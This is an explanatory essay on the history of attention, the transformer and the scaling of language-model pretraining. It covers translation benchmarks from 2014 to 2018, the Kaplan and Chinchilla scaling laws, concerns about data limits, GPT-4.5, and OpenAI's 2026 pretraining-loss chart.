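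On English-to-French translation, attention raised BLEU from 17.8 to 26.8 when Bahdanau and colleagues trained systems with and without it on sentences of up to 50 words. The system without attention, which encoded each sentence as one vector, became much worse as test sentences got longer, while the attention system showed no decline even at 50 words or more. After longer training, the attention system reached 28.5, still below the 33.3 of Moses, a phrase-based system that used the older statistical method of assembling translations from short phrases. But the network's vocabulary was only 30,000 words, and on sentences without unknown words it scored slightly higher than Moses, 36.2 against 35.6.

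### The transformer's self-attention

Even with attention, a recurrent network must compute the hidden state for word 49 before the one for word 50, and adding processors does not let it compute both at once. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, needed about six days on 96 graphics processors to train a basic English–French model.

In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, a network without recurrence, in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). The transformer uses self-attention, which is attention between the words of the same sentence.

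1. It multiplies the token's vector by three matrices of learned parameters, which gives three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value.
2. It takes the dot product of this token's query with the key of every token in the sentence (multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products) and divides each result by the square root of the key's length.
3. It turns these scores into weights with the softmax function.
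4. It adds up the values of all the tokens, each multiplied by its weight. The sum is the token's output from the layer.

In matrix form, with Q, K and V holding the queries, keys and values of all tokens and d_k the length of a key:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

In this example, the tokens are "river", "bank" and "flooded", and the layer is updating "bank". The scores and two-number values are invented.

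| Token | Score | Exponential of score | Weight | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| river | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| bank | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 1) |
| flooded | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 1) |

The exponentials add up to 11.11, and dividing each by this total gives the weights. The output for "bank" is 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 1), or about (0.76, 0.33). Two thirds of the weight is on "river", so later layers can treat "bank" as the edge of a river rather than a place to keep money.

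The division in step 2 keeps the weights from becoming too extreme. The original transformer has keys of length 64, so it divides by 8. Without this division, the scores of 2, 1 and 0 would be 16, 8 and 0, and "river" would get more than 99.9% of the weight. Small changes in the scores would then hardly affect the output, and the training signal would almost disappear.

A self-attention layer doesn't need one token's result to compute another's, so a computer can process the whole sentence at once. For a sentence of n tokens and vectors of length d, the layer takes on the order of n² × d operations, and a recurrent layer takes on the order of n × d². With d = 512, self-attention needs about a tenth as many operations as a recurrent layer for 50 tokens and about ten times as many for 5,000.

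Each layer of the original model runs eight of these calculations, called heads, side by side with different matrices. Using one head instead of eight lowered BLEU by 0.9 points. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately, and skip connections go around both the attention heads and this network. Since self-attention by itself ignores word order, the model adds numbers that encode each token's position. The decoder also blocks attention to later tokens, because they do not exist yet during translation.

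### Translation scores from 2014 to 2018

Researchers most often compared these systems on the English–German dataset from the 2014 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT), which has about 4.5 million translated sentence pairs for training. An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained models.

| Year | System | BLEU, single model | BLEU, ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
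| 2014 | Phrase-based | 20.7 | |
| 2014 | Recurrent, with Bahdanau's attention | 16.5 | |
| 2015 | Recurrent, 4 layers, with attention | 19.0 | 23.0 |
| 2016 | Recurrent, 16 layers, with attention | 20.6 | |
| 2016 | Google's LSTM system, with attention | 24.6 | 26.3 |
| 2017 | Convolutional, with attention | 25.2 | 26.4 |
| 2017 | Transformer | 28.4 | |
| 2018 | Transformer with relative positions | 29.2 | |
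| 2018 | Transformer with larger batches | 29.3 | |
| 2018 | The same, with over 30 times more sentence pairs | 29.8 | |
| 2018 | Transformer with back-translation | 35.0 | |

*Look-ahead Attention for Generation in Neural Machine Translation* (2017) lists the single-model score for 2015. Luong, Pham and Manning (2015) report the ensemble score for that year in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*. They found that adding attention to their recurrent network raised its score by 2.8 points, and that focusing attention on a small part of the source sentence added another 0.9.

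The Google system improved on this with eight-layer networks, skip connections and "wordpieces", which split rare words into common fragments. For German, which has many long compound words, the same network had a BLEU score of 23.1 with whole words and 24.6 with wordpieces. Wu and colleagues also found that BLEU could be misleading. Extra training aimed directly at the metric raised their English–French ensemble from 40.35 to 41.16, but people rated the two versions' translations almost equally, at 4.46 before and 4.44 after on a scale up to 6.

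The transformer translated better than Google's LSTM model and could do so with less training compute. Vaswani and colleagues estimated that the single LSTM model took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP to train for English-to-German translation. The smaller transformer took a seventh of that and scored 27.3 BLEU, 2.7 points more than the LSTM. The larger one took about as much compute as the LSTM and scored 3.8 points more.

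Improvement slowed over the next year, at least with the same kind of data. The best published score from WMT's sentence pairs alone rose from 28.4 in June 2017 to 29.3 in June 2018. *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Edunov and colleagues, 2018) reached 29.3 with batches of about 400,000 tokens, up from 25,000. A batch is the text processed before each change to the parameters. Large batches mainly sped up training, because they let many processors share the work. Together with lower-precision arithmetic and 128 processors instead of 8, they cut the time to reach a fixed loss from almost 24 hours to 32 minutes. Ott and colleagues then added web text to get more than 30 times as many sentence pairs, but the score rose by only half a point, and the English–French score fell.

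Back-translation, a method from before the transformer, improved transformers by giving them more training data. Pairs of translated sentences are scarce, but text in a single language is plentiful. To train an English-to-German system, a German-to-English system first translates ordinary German text into English. The English-to-German system then trains on the resulting pairs, with the imperfect English as input and the real German as the target. In *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018), researchers from Facebook and Google started with a transformer that scored 30.9 after training on 5.2 million genuine pairs. Adding 24 million back-translated sentences raised the score to 34.5, and using all 226 million raised it to 35.0. The commercial translator DeepL, which trained on its own high-quality sentence pairs, scored 33.3.

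Part of the gain from back-translation may come from how the test set was built. Some test sentences were written in German and translated into English by people, so the German reference is natural text, like the text used in back-translation. *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation* (2019) separates these sentences from those first written in English in the 2018 WMT contest. The winning Facebook system gained mostly on the sentences first written in German, and many competitors did better on those first written in English.

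The curve for supervised translation, which learns from human-translated pairs, flattened, as each further gain took much more data, but it had probably not reached a hard limit. The back-translation researchers scored 30.9 before adding any German text, already higher than 29.3, with only a slightly larger set of pairs. Translation systems as a whole kept improving because researchers had found a more plentiful input in untranslated text. A year later, *Facebook FAIR's WMT19 News Translation Task Submission* (2019) reported another 4.5 points over the same team's 2018 entry. The team credited most of this gain to larger models, more back-translation and a better way of choosing among candidate translations.

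### How much of the gain came from the transformer

The transformer came with several improvements to training that could also have helped older networks. Chen, Firat and colleagues at Google, including two of the transformer's inventors, tested this in *The Best of Both Worlds* (2018). They added multi-head attention, layer normalisation (a variant of batch normalisation) and newer training methods to an LSTM network, then trained it with the same software and data as the models they compared it with.

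| Model | BLEU, English–German | Parameters (million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional | 25.01 | 263 |
| Transformer, base | 27.26 | 93 |
| Transformer, big | 27.94 | 375 |
| Improved LSTM | 28.49 | 379 |

The improved LSTM scored 3.8 points higher than Google's 2016 system and half a point higher than the transformer. Hybrids of the LSTM and the transformer did better still. The LSTM used about 1.7 times as many processor-hours as the transformer, with 32 processors running for 40 hours compared with 16 for 48 hours. Even so, on a few million sentence pairs, most of the transformer's apparent advantage came from techniques that the LSTM could also use. If a new S-curve requires a method that the old one can't match with the same resources, the transformer looks like a weak candidate for one in translation.

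The transformer and the LSTM showed an early sign of responding differently to more computation. *The University of Cambridge's Machine Translation Systems for WMT18* (2018) reports results for several kinds of network trained on the same equipment. Larger batches, which simulated up to 16 processors, significantly improved the transformer, but longer training did not improve the LSTM.

### How the transformer's advantage depends on compute

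Researchers usually compare two methods by the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the better one reduces the compute needed for the same performance. Most studies treat it as one number. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a formula to results from published models and estimated the transformer's gain over other architectures at 7.2, with a 95% range from 3.3 to 45.7. This equals nearly two years of algorithmic progress at the average rate they found. The rate of algorithmic progress did not clearly fall after the transformer's release.

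*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lets the gain from a new method vary with compute. It defines a function f(C) so that training with the new method on C / f(C) units of compute performs as well as training with the old method on C units. If f(C) is 10 when C is 1,000, the new method needs 100 units to match the old method's performance with 1,000.

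The MIT-led team trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size on the same web text. For each type, they fitted the best results to

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−a)

where 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid on this text, and A and a are constants. The exponent a was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. Ten times more compute therefore removes about 14% of the LSTM's avoidable loss but 19% of the transformer's.

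Because of this small difference, the transformer needs a shrinking fraction of the LSTM's compute to reach the same loss. If the LSTM needs C and the transformer needs C / f(C), then f(C) is proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

| Point of comparison | Compute-equivalent gain of the transformer over the LSTM |
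| --- | --- |
| Loss of 5.3 (weak model) | 7.9 |
| Loss of 4.4 (somewhat better model) | 29 |
| Compute levels of 2017 | about 77 |
| Compute levels of 2023 | 352 |

Gundlach and colleagues state the two thresholds as 3.4 and 2.5 above the floor of 1.9, which gives losses of 5.3 and 4.4. Models at either threshold are poor. They typically give the correct next token a probability of 0.5% at a loss of 5.3 and about 1.2% at 4.4.

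The 352-fold figure is part of an extrapolated total gain of 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023. A better split of compute between model size and data (the change from the Kaplan to the Chinchilla scaling law) contributes another factor of 3.7, and all the other innovations in the study add a factor of 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, where the factors add up, the switch from the LSTM to the transformer accounts for 72% of the total. Ho and colleagues had estimated a larger total of about 22,000-fold for the same years. Data, tokenizers, innovations outside the study or an error in the exponents might explain the difference.

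Later refinements of the transformer mattered surprisingly little in these experiments. When the team reversed four of the changes made since 2017, such as how the network encodes positions, the older version needed only about a third more compute, and its exponent was almost the same (0.089). The original transformer therefore seems to have had the scaling advantage already.

The exact numbers are uncertain. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and took roughly 10^17 FLOP to train, about a hundredth of what the 2017 translation transformer used and a hundred-thousandth of the 2023 level. The figures for 2017 and 2023 are therefore extrapolations. If the difference between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain would range from 485 to 35,860.

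The LSTM may also have been weaker than it needed to be, and better settings could narrow the gap. It had only one layer because two layers did worse at every size tested, although deep LSTMs worked best in Google's translation system. During training, its learning signal reached back only 32 tokens, while the transformer worked on 128 at a time. The team left out later LSTM variants and points out that researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers but hardly any time learning how to scale LSTMs.

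Even if the true factor is several times smaller, an advantage that grows with compute complicates the S-curve description. In 2018 the transformer was roughly level with a well-tuned LSTM on translation, and most of its value appeared only when developers trained it with far more compute. Larger training runs also define the next curve in the series, the scaling of pretraining. Some of the gain that people credit to scaling therefore came from the transformer, which would have gained less over earlier models without scaling.

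The choice of baseline also affects how progress looks on a chart. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token, and assume that developers train each with more compute than the last. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it does not grow relative to ordinary transformers, because the advantage over them stays at a factor of two. A chart that uses the LSTM as its baseline would therefore show steady algorithmic progress for years, even if researchers had stopped inventing new methods.

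### Whether another architecture could have served

Some researchers think the transformer was just the design that companies happened to scale. Convolutional networks matched vision transformers given similar compute, which supports this view for vision, and the improved LSTM of 2018 supports it for translation. For language modelling, the main evidence against it is the difference in exponents, but that difference depends on one small set of experiments with an architecture that few people had tried to optimise.

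State-space models are more recent and resemble LSTMs. They also carry a fixed-size state from token to token, so their computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, while attention's grows with its square. Unlike an LSTM, they update the state with mostly linear operations, which lets a computer process a whole sequence in parallel during training and removes the LSTM's biggest practical disadvantage. The state still has to compress everything the model has read, which is a milder form of the 2014 bottleneck, so many designers combine state-space layers with attention.

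Nvidia's Nemotron-H and IBM's Granite 4.0, both from 2025, are hybrids that use attention in only a minority of their layers. They suggest that a capable language model does not need attention in every layer. This only partly supports the idea that the transformer was replaceable, because the hybrids keep some attention and build on years of experience with training transformers. They are also promoted mainly for processing long texts more efficiently, which does not show how fast their loss falls with training compute. To settle that, someone would have to train hybrids and transformers across a wide range of compute and compare the exponents. The leading companies do not publish the full designs of their 2026 flagship models, so outsiders cannot tell how much those models still rely on standard attention.

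## Scaling up transformer pretraining, 2018 to 2026

By 2018, translation researchers were improving their systems more by adding untranslated text than by adding translated sentence pairs. Plain text soon became the main training data for language models. A developer pretrains a transformer once, at great expense, to predict ordinary text, then adapts it to many tasks. Between 2018 and 2023, the compute used in OpenAI's largest pretraining runs grew roughly 100,000-fold.

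### Next-token pretraining and the GPT series

Pretraining needs no human labels because the model learns to predict the next token, which is already in the text. After "The ship sailed into the", for example, training raises the probability of "harbour". This works at every position, so a novel of 100,000 tokens yields about 100,000 examples. Attention in these models cannot reach later tokens, so one pass over a passage produces all its predictions. The model first lowers its loss by learning spelling and grammar. Lowering it further requires some knowledge of the world, for example to predict a sentence such as "Water boils at 100 degrees".

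Earlier in 2018, ULMFiT and ELMo had used LSTMs pretrained on plain text to improve results on small labelled datasets. The transformer's main advantage over LSTMs was that it improved more with scale.

OpenAI published the first GPT (generative pre-trained transformer) in June 2018. Its researchers pretrained it on about 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it on labelled examples of each task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. It set new records on 9 of the 12 datasets they tried. Google's BERT followed in October. It was trained to fill in hidden words, which made up 15% of the text, using the words on both sides. BERT scored 80.5 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, 7.7 points more than GPT. But a model that fills gaps has no natural way of writing new text, and OpenAI kept training its models to predict the next token.

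| Model | Date | Parameters | Training text | Training compute (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT | June 2018 | 117 million | about 7,000 books | about 8 × 10^19 |
| BERT (large) | October 2018 | 340 million | 3.3 billion words | unpublished |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 8 million web pages | roughly 10^21 (estimate) |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens | 3.1 × 10^23 |
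| GPT-4 | March 2023 | unpublished | unpublished | roughly 10^25 (estimate) |

The two estimates follow from figures in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the newsletter Transformer that puts the usual step between GPT generations at about 100x.

OpenAI tested GPT-2 without fine-tuning it for each task. Adding "TL;DR:" after an article was enough to get a rough summary. The model scored a poor 11.5 BLEU on French-to-English translation, but its training text contained only about 10 megabytes of French.

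GPT-3 turned prompting from a curiosity into a method. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) put solved examples, typically 10 to 100, into the prompt and asked the model to complete a new case. The parameters did not change, so the same network could switch from translation to trivia within seconds.

| Test | GPT-3, few-shot | Best earlier result |
| --- | --- | --- |
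| Predicting a passage's last word (LAMBADA), % | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA), % | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| German-to-English translation, BLEU | 40.6 | 40.2 |
| English-to-German translation, BLEU | 29.7 | 41.2 |
| Language understanding (SuperGLUE) | 71.8 | 89.0 |

A general model matched specialised translation models in one direction but fell far behind them in the other. It also had odd weaknesses, such as scoring 49%, no better than guessing, on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

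The arithmetic results bear most directly on S-curves, because accuracy on two-digit addition rose along an S-curve as models grew, while the loss fell smoothly. Much smaller versions of GPT-3 could hardly do two-digit addition at all, a version with 13 billion parameters was right only about half the time, and GPT-3 itself was right every time. On longer numbers, GPT-3 got 80% of three-digit additions right but only 9% of five-digit ones.

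OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, data and compute, citing competition and safety. It did report that, before the run finished, its researchers accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code. They extrapolated from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, though they could not predict every skill this way.

### The Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws

That kind of forecast goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI (2020), who trained many transformers of different sizes for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that the loss follows a power law in each input, as long as the other inputs are not holding the model back:

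L ∝ N^(−0.076), L ∝ D^(−0.095), L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the compute. The exponents are small, so large increases in scale reduce the loss only slightly. Because L scales as C^(−0.05), halving the loss requires increasing compute by a factor of 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million.

| Compute, relative to the start | Loss, % of the start | Fall from the row above, in points |
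| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | |
| 10 | 89.1 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 79.4 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 70.8 | 8.6 |
| 10,000 | 63.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 56.2 | 6.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 50.1 | 6.1 |

GPT-4 used roughly 10,000 times the compute of GPT-2. By this scaling law alone, that increase would have lowered the loss by 37%. Most people who used both models would call the difference far larger, which is a good reason not to judge pretraining by how much the loss falls.

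Kaplan and colleagues also recommended using most of any extra compute to train a larger model, so that ten times the compute meant about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the training text. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, reflects that advice.

The advice turned out to be wrong, largely because of how Kaplan's team had set the training schedule for runs of different lengths. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and fitted a formula with a floor:

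L(N, D) = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

E is 1.69, the loss that no model can avoid on this text. A, 406.4, scales the penalty for having too few parameters, and B, 410.7, scales the penalty for too little text. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. To get the lowest loss from a given compute budget, N and D should both grow roughly with the square root of compute. That works out at about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3.

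To test this, the team trained Chinchilla on nearly five times as much text as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Penalty for too few parameters | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for too little text | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Loss from the formula | 1.99 | 1.94 |
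| Score on MMLU, a broad exam (%) | 60.0 | 67.6 |

The first five rows use only the published formula and sizes. Gopher's shortage of text added five times as much to its loss as its shortage of parameters did. Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same compute, and a difference of 0.06 in their loss corresponded to a difference of 7.6 points on the exam.

The two laws imply that further progress takes very different amounts of compute. In Hoffmann's formula, if N and D grow in the best proportion, the avoidable part of the loss falls as C^(−0.154), so halving it takes only about 90 times the compute. But the avoidable part is already small, and halving it for Chinchilla would lower the total loss by just 6%, from 1.94 to 1.81. How much room is left for improvement depends on the floor, which nobody knows precisely. *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues,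 2024) refitted the same data and got a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69.

### Why a power law has no midpoint

Unlike an S-curve, a power law relating loss to compute never speeds up, so it has no midpoint. The first tenfold increase in compute lowers loss the most in absolute terms, and each later one lowers it less. The gains still shrink if loss has a minimum it can't go below, because the loss above that minimum follows a power law. They also shrink from year to year if compute grows by a fixed factor each year, because the loss above the minimum then falls by a fixed percentage each year.

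People who call pretraining "saturated" therefore cannot mean that its loss has passed a midpoint. They could mean that suitable text has run out (the second of the three senses of saturation), that the next tenfold increase costs more than anyone will pay (the third), or that the loss keeps falling as predicted but the improvement no longer brings skills that anybody wants. This last claim resembles a benchmark at its ceiling, except that usefulness levels off instead of the score. The evidence since 2024 includes signs of all three.

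### The limit on available text

Hoffmann's result called for much more text, which made the supply a more urgent concern. In the 2024 version of *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated that the stock of usable public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens. They expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032.

Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, published in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the estimated stock of text. The compute used to train the most compute-intensive models has been growing about fivefold a year. If training text grows with the square root of compute, it grows about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would increase twentyfold in 3.7 years and reach the estimated stock in about 2028, which is within the estimated range.

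Developers may run out of text sooner. According to Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, leading companies now train models on up to 100 times more text than the Chinchilla proportions call for. A small model trained for a long time costs more to produce than the best-proportioned model of equal quality, but it costs less to run, and companies run these models an enormous number of times. To stretch the supply, a developer can repeat the same text several times, buy private archives, or have models write synthetic text. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic text can replace real text. They warn that if its benefits are limited, the main driver of pretraining progress will stall, though they say they have no active reason to expect this.

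### The reports of a wall and GPT-4.5

In November 2024 three news organisations reported within a week that scaling was producing smaller gains than AI companies had hoped. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that some employees doubted it was reliably better at coding. Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, as saying that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Bloomberg reported that Google's next Gemini was falling short of internal hopes and that Anthropic had delayed its largest model. Most of these claims came from unnamed employees, and none of the reports gave loss or compute figures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on social media that "there is no wall".

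Sutskever made a different case a month later at the NeurIPS conference in Vancouver. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", he said, because compute keeps growing while "we have but one internet". He compared text to a fossil fuel because its supply is limited, but he did not show that returns on existing text had fallen. He suggested synthetic data, agents and more computation at answer time as possible successors. He has since divided the period into ages of research and scaling.

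Orion came out in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. OpenAI used about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, and the run was difficult to engineer. In a discussion that Lockwood quotes in *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, recalled that no single cluster of chips was large enough, so the company had to train across several. OpenAI's launch figures were mixed.

| Test (% correct) | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
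| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |

GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, on every benchmark listed, with a large gain in factual knowledge. It scored far lower in mathematics and coding than o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI had released a month earlier. Lockwood lists its prices at 75 dollars per million input tokens and 150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times those he gives for GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew it from its developer service that summer. Josh You, a data analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6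 Sonnet, which from OpenAI's perspective was "a big disaster".

In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow asked whether GPT-4.5 fell below the scaling trend or the trend was never that exciting. To estimate the trend, tmychow used Meta's Llama 3 family, eight text-only models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, all released within eight months of 2024. Meta's methods presumably changed little in that time, so the differences between the models should come mainly from compute. Extrapolating the relation between compute and benchmark scores to ten times GPT-4's compute, tmychow found GPT-4.5 on the trend or slightly above it.

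The comparison probably overstates somewhat how much GPT-4.5 gained from compute. OpenAI had nearly two years after GPT-4 to improve its data and methods, and the Llama trend leaves such improvements out. Since GPT-4.5 was only just on the trend line, its compute may have contributed less than the line suggests. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a collapse in returns, because earlier tenfold increases in compute had produced gains of about the same size. By early 2025, though, there were cheaper ways to improve models.

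### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). This is an estimate, because OpenAI published no figures. If GPT-5 had continued the old pattern, it would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, which the publication *Transformer* compares to repeating GPT-2's training a million times.

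Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. Then, with new techniques for reasoning models, multiplying post-training compute by a given factor began to improve models at least as much as multiplying pretraining compute by the same factor. In Epoch AI's illustrative budget of $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training, tripling pretraining costs another $400 million, while tripling post-training costs another $4 million. If both bring the same improvement, scaling post-training achieves it for a hundredth of the cost, so a company would choose to scale post-training.

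Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining, spending $20 million instead of $200 million. It calls this a rough figure because the data are limited and the result varies between benchmarks. OpenAI could in principle have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but it had not yet done the experiments or collected the training data this required, and it was under pressure from competitors.

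OpenAI would still have moved its money even if the scaling law had held exactly. Its total spending did not fall. Epoch AI cites projections that put OpenAI's computing costs for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. Final training runs are a small part of that. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* uses press reports to show that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments.

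Scaling post-training alone would not stay cheap for long, because post-training compute was growing so fast that tripling it would soon cost about as much as tripling all training compute. Epoch AI thought this pace could not last much more than a year, and predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

A less flattering account of the same period is that OpenAI tried and failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, which the LessWrong user gw (2026) calls basically common knowledge in *gw's Shortform*. The two accounts are reasonably compatible, since large runs were hard to get right and a cheaper route to better products made fixing them less urgent.

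### Better data and better methods

The same amount of compute also produces a better model than it used to. Patel and Han tried to measure how much of the improvement came from data and how much from model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text, and trained combinations of the two at several sizes. Losses on different training texts are not comparable, so they compared average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

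At 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two factors multiply, the total reduction is about 44-fold, or nearly a halving every year. The two effects seem mostly independent, since adding them accounts for 88% of the variation in scores. The small contribution from models agrees with the earlier finding that refinements to the transformer after 2017 saved little compute.

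Training data improved partly because there was more of it. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 the public collections drew on scrapes of the whole web, and their makers filtered pages with a classifier that predicts which ones will improve a model.

Patel and Han are rightly cautious about extending this result to the largest models, since GPT-3 alone used some 30,000 times more compute than their biggest runs. A small network has little capacity and gains a lot from carefully selected text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. The factor of 3.7 also understates what model research achieved, because much of that research went into preventing failures at scale, such as exploding gradients or chips running out of memory. Those changes save nothing in a small run, but a large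 run would not work without them.

Pretraining fits the S-curve description awkwardly because it has at least three inputs that people can increase (compute, text, and the quality of the text and methods), and these need not level off together.

### The state of pretraining in 2026

Outsiders had no series of losses from any leading developer until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published one in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It covers the base models (models after pretraining only) from GPT-3.5 on, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model, which means the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

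Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), writing for METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the first rate and less than five months at the second.

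In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, although they are almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. GPT-4.5's loss was close to that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. The large pretraining run of 2025 had worked as intended, and OpenAI needed about a year to reach the same level again with models it was willing to sell.

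That detail also makes the factor of seven less reliable. OpenAI's chart shows only the models the company chose to release, so part of the flat stretch reflects a commercial decision. If OpenAI had kept building on a base as large as GPT-4.5, the loss would have fallen earlier and the drop in 2026 would look gentler.

Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although AI systems contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. The user gw goes further and thinks catching up should be the default explanation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a pretraining run code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the break.

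A rough calculation supports gw. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.05, going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 37 times the compute, or an equivalent improvement in methods. Ho and colleagues found that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that pace, better methods alone would have been equivalent to about 38 times the compute in the three and a half years after GPT-4. So the fast fall of 2026 may have done little more than return OpenAI to the older trend. But the exponent comes from web text, and code may have a different one, so the 37 could easily be off by a factor of three.

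The measurement has also been questioned. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures ignore a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict. With tokens 5% longer, a model with a loss of 0.91 per token would be as good as one with 0.87 under the old tokenizer, so the chart would not show some of the progress made after GPT-4. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out. Since the test consists of code, a developer can also lower the loss by adding more code to the training mix, without making the model better at anything else.

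Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the chart as confirmation that pretraining never stopped working and was merely boring next to reinforcement learning. He also notes that the chart doesn't have training compute on its horizontal axis, which is where falling returns would show. The chart rules out the claim that OpenAI's pretraining had hit a hard limit by 2025, because the loss has since fallen a good deal further, but it doesn't show how much more compute each further reduction in loss now takes.

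Pachocki thinks the lower loss brought useful skills. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for over a year, and he says the groundbreaking results began when it switched to the model with a loss of about 0.76. He expects more new capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know which. Mowshowitz objects that everything in these systems improves over time, so a correlation between loss and mathematical ability is no surprise. Google DeepMind researchers also warned that a low perplexity score does not prove a model accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. These objections are fair, but the stronger products of 2026 at least make it harder to argue, as critics of GPT-4.5 did, that a lower loss no longer mattered.

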